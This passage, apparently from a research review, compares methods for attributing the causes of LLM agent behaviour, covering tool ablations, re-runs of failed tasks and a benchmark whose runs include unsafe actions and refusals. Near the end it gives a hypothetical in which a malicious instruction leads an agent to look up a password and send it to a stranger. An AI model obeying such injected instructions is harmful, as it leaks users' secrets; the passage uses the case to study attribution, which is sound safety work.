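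Khoeurn and colleagues separated the two by replacing the translator with a lookup that returned the names but wrote no query. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed with Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over three runs. In the last column, meaningless codes replaced the real names, so the agent could not guess them.

| Tool available | BigQuery databases | SQLite databases | SQLite with coded names |
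|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 64.8 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Lookup | 83.1 | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| Neither | 58.2 | 76.8 | 22.2 |

On BigQuery, the translator appears to add 6.6 percentage points to the success rate, which is not statistically significant. This is the net of a 24.9-point gain from seeing the names and an 18.3-point loss from using the translator to get them. With coded names, the lookup still does better than the translator, even though removing the translator lowers success by 56.8 points and makes it look indispensable. The lookup scored higher in all eight tested combinations of model and database, significantly so in six.

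This resembles the split between direct and mediated effects, with the information playing the part of the mediator. The match isn't perfect, because the translator sometimes failed and revealed less than the lookup did. When Khoeurn and colleagues kept only the BigQuery runs in which the translator had revealed at least as many of the needed columns, its disadvantage shrank from 16.1 to 13.3 points. (Both figures cover only the tasks with a published reference query.)

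They also re-ran the same agent on BigQuery, and about a fifth of the tasks switched between success and failure by chance. Re-running one task once is therefore weak evidence about any tool.

An agent can also make up for lost information by fetching it again. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers business questions at a large e-commerce company and shortens old tool results to save space. Simply truncating every result to half its length raised the total text processed by about 3 per cent, because the agent repeated calls whose results it still needed.

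Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict how much extra work shortening each result would cause later. To check it, they restarted the agent from saved points, with and without the full result, using the same three random seeds for both. The predicted and measured amounts of extra work had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the model identified 82 per cent of the top three results, ranked by the extra work that shortening them caused. So a score that takes little compute can work reasonably well if it has learned from the consequences of whole runs. The measurement covered repeated calls and text processed, but not whether the final answer was right.

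A similar problem arises with written reasoning, where a model may restate a sentence that a researcher has removed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) therefore regenerates the text repeatedly until the sentence's content stays out, then measures that content's effect.

### A successful re-run doesn't identify the fault

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, applied Shah's method to failures whose causes they could check. The software between a model and a program sometimes alters a correct command, for example by dropping its quotation marks. Yang and colleagues re-ran failed tasks eight times from each step. At least one re-run succeeded in 12 of 67 failures where the software had altered a command, and in 29 of 53 where it had not. A successful re-run shows that another choice could have avoided the failure, but the model's original choice may still have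 been correct.

In a more specific intervention, Yang and colleagues kept all the agent's recorded actions and repaired only the faulty link in the software. After the repair, 137 of the 173 failed tasks with an altered command succeeded, but none of the 187 without one did.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace a step with a correction written by a language model. They report that this turned 42.7 per cent of 1,299 failed runs into successes. But they re-executed the later steps only on the coding tasks, where the figure was 41.2 per cent. On the mathematics, web-search and medical tasks, a model predicted what would have happened. They count a step as responsible if any of three corrections works, so their method finds where a run could be rescued, which may not be where it went wrong.

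### A benchmark for long agent runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for methods that rank the causes of an agent's behaviour. It contains 1,351 recorded runs, each with up to 97 components, such as user messages, tool results and stored memories. In 409 runs the behaviour to explain is an action that serves the user's task, in 532 it is an unsafe action, and in 410 it is a refusal.

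Each run has one component labelled as the main cause. Some unsafe runs also have labels for an *attack chain*, through which a harmful influence spread, and an *execution chain*, through which the agent carried out the action. Language models helped write the labels, a program checked their order and format, and a language model reviewed their meaning. Chen and colleagues say people also reviewed them.

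They tested two simple scores based on the probability p that a model gives to the recorded behaviour y. The *incremental* score reveals the components c₁, c₂ and so on in order, and measures how much each one raises this probability:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

The leave-one-out score measures how much the average log-probability per word in y falls when one component is deleted from the full record. The incremental score ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9 per cent of runs, and leave-one-out did so in 53.7 per cent. The table separates runs in which the labelled cause came immediately before the behaviour from those in which it came earlier.

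| Behaviour | Incremental, cause just before, per cent | Incremental, earlier cause, per cent | Leave-one-out, cause just before, per cent | Leave-one-out, earlier cause, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action serving the task | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe action | 41.3 | 30.1 | 85.2 | 36.8 |
| Refusal | 18.0 | 12.7 | 94.6 | 44.6 |

(The scores of 100 per cent come from very short runs, with almost nothing else to choose from.)

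Neither method re-runs the agent. Leave-one-out keeps every later component as recorded, so it measures something close to a direct effect. Suppose a malicious instruction makes an agent look up a password and then send it to a stranger. Deleting the instruction from the record leaves the lookup and the password in place, so sending the password may still seem likely. This would help explain why leave-one-out does so much worse on earlier causes, although those runs also have more components to choose from.

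The results for chains fit this explanation. Leave-one-out ranked 64 to 90 per cent of the execution-chain components in its top three, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack-chain components, which act through later steps.

The benchmark's labels are judgements about causes, which Chen and colleagues did not test by changing the labelled components and re-running the agents. A high score therefore shows agreement with those judgements, and a method that correctly measured total effects could still lose points where the judgements are wrong.
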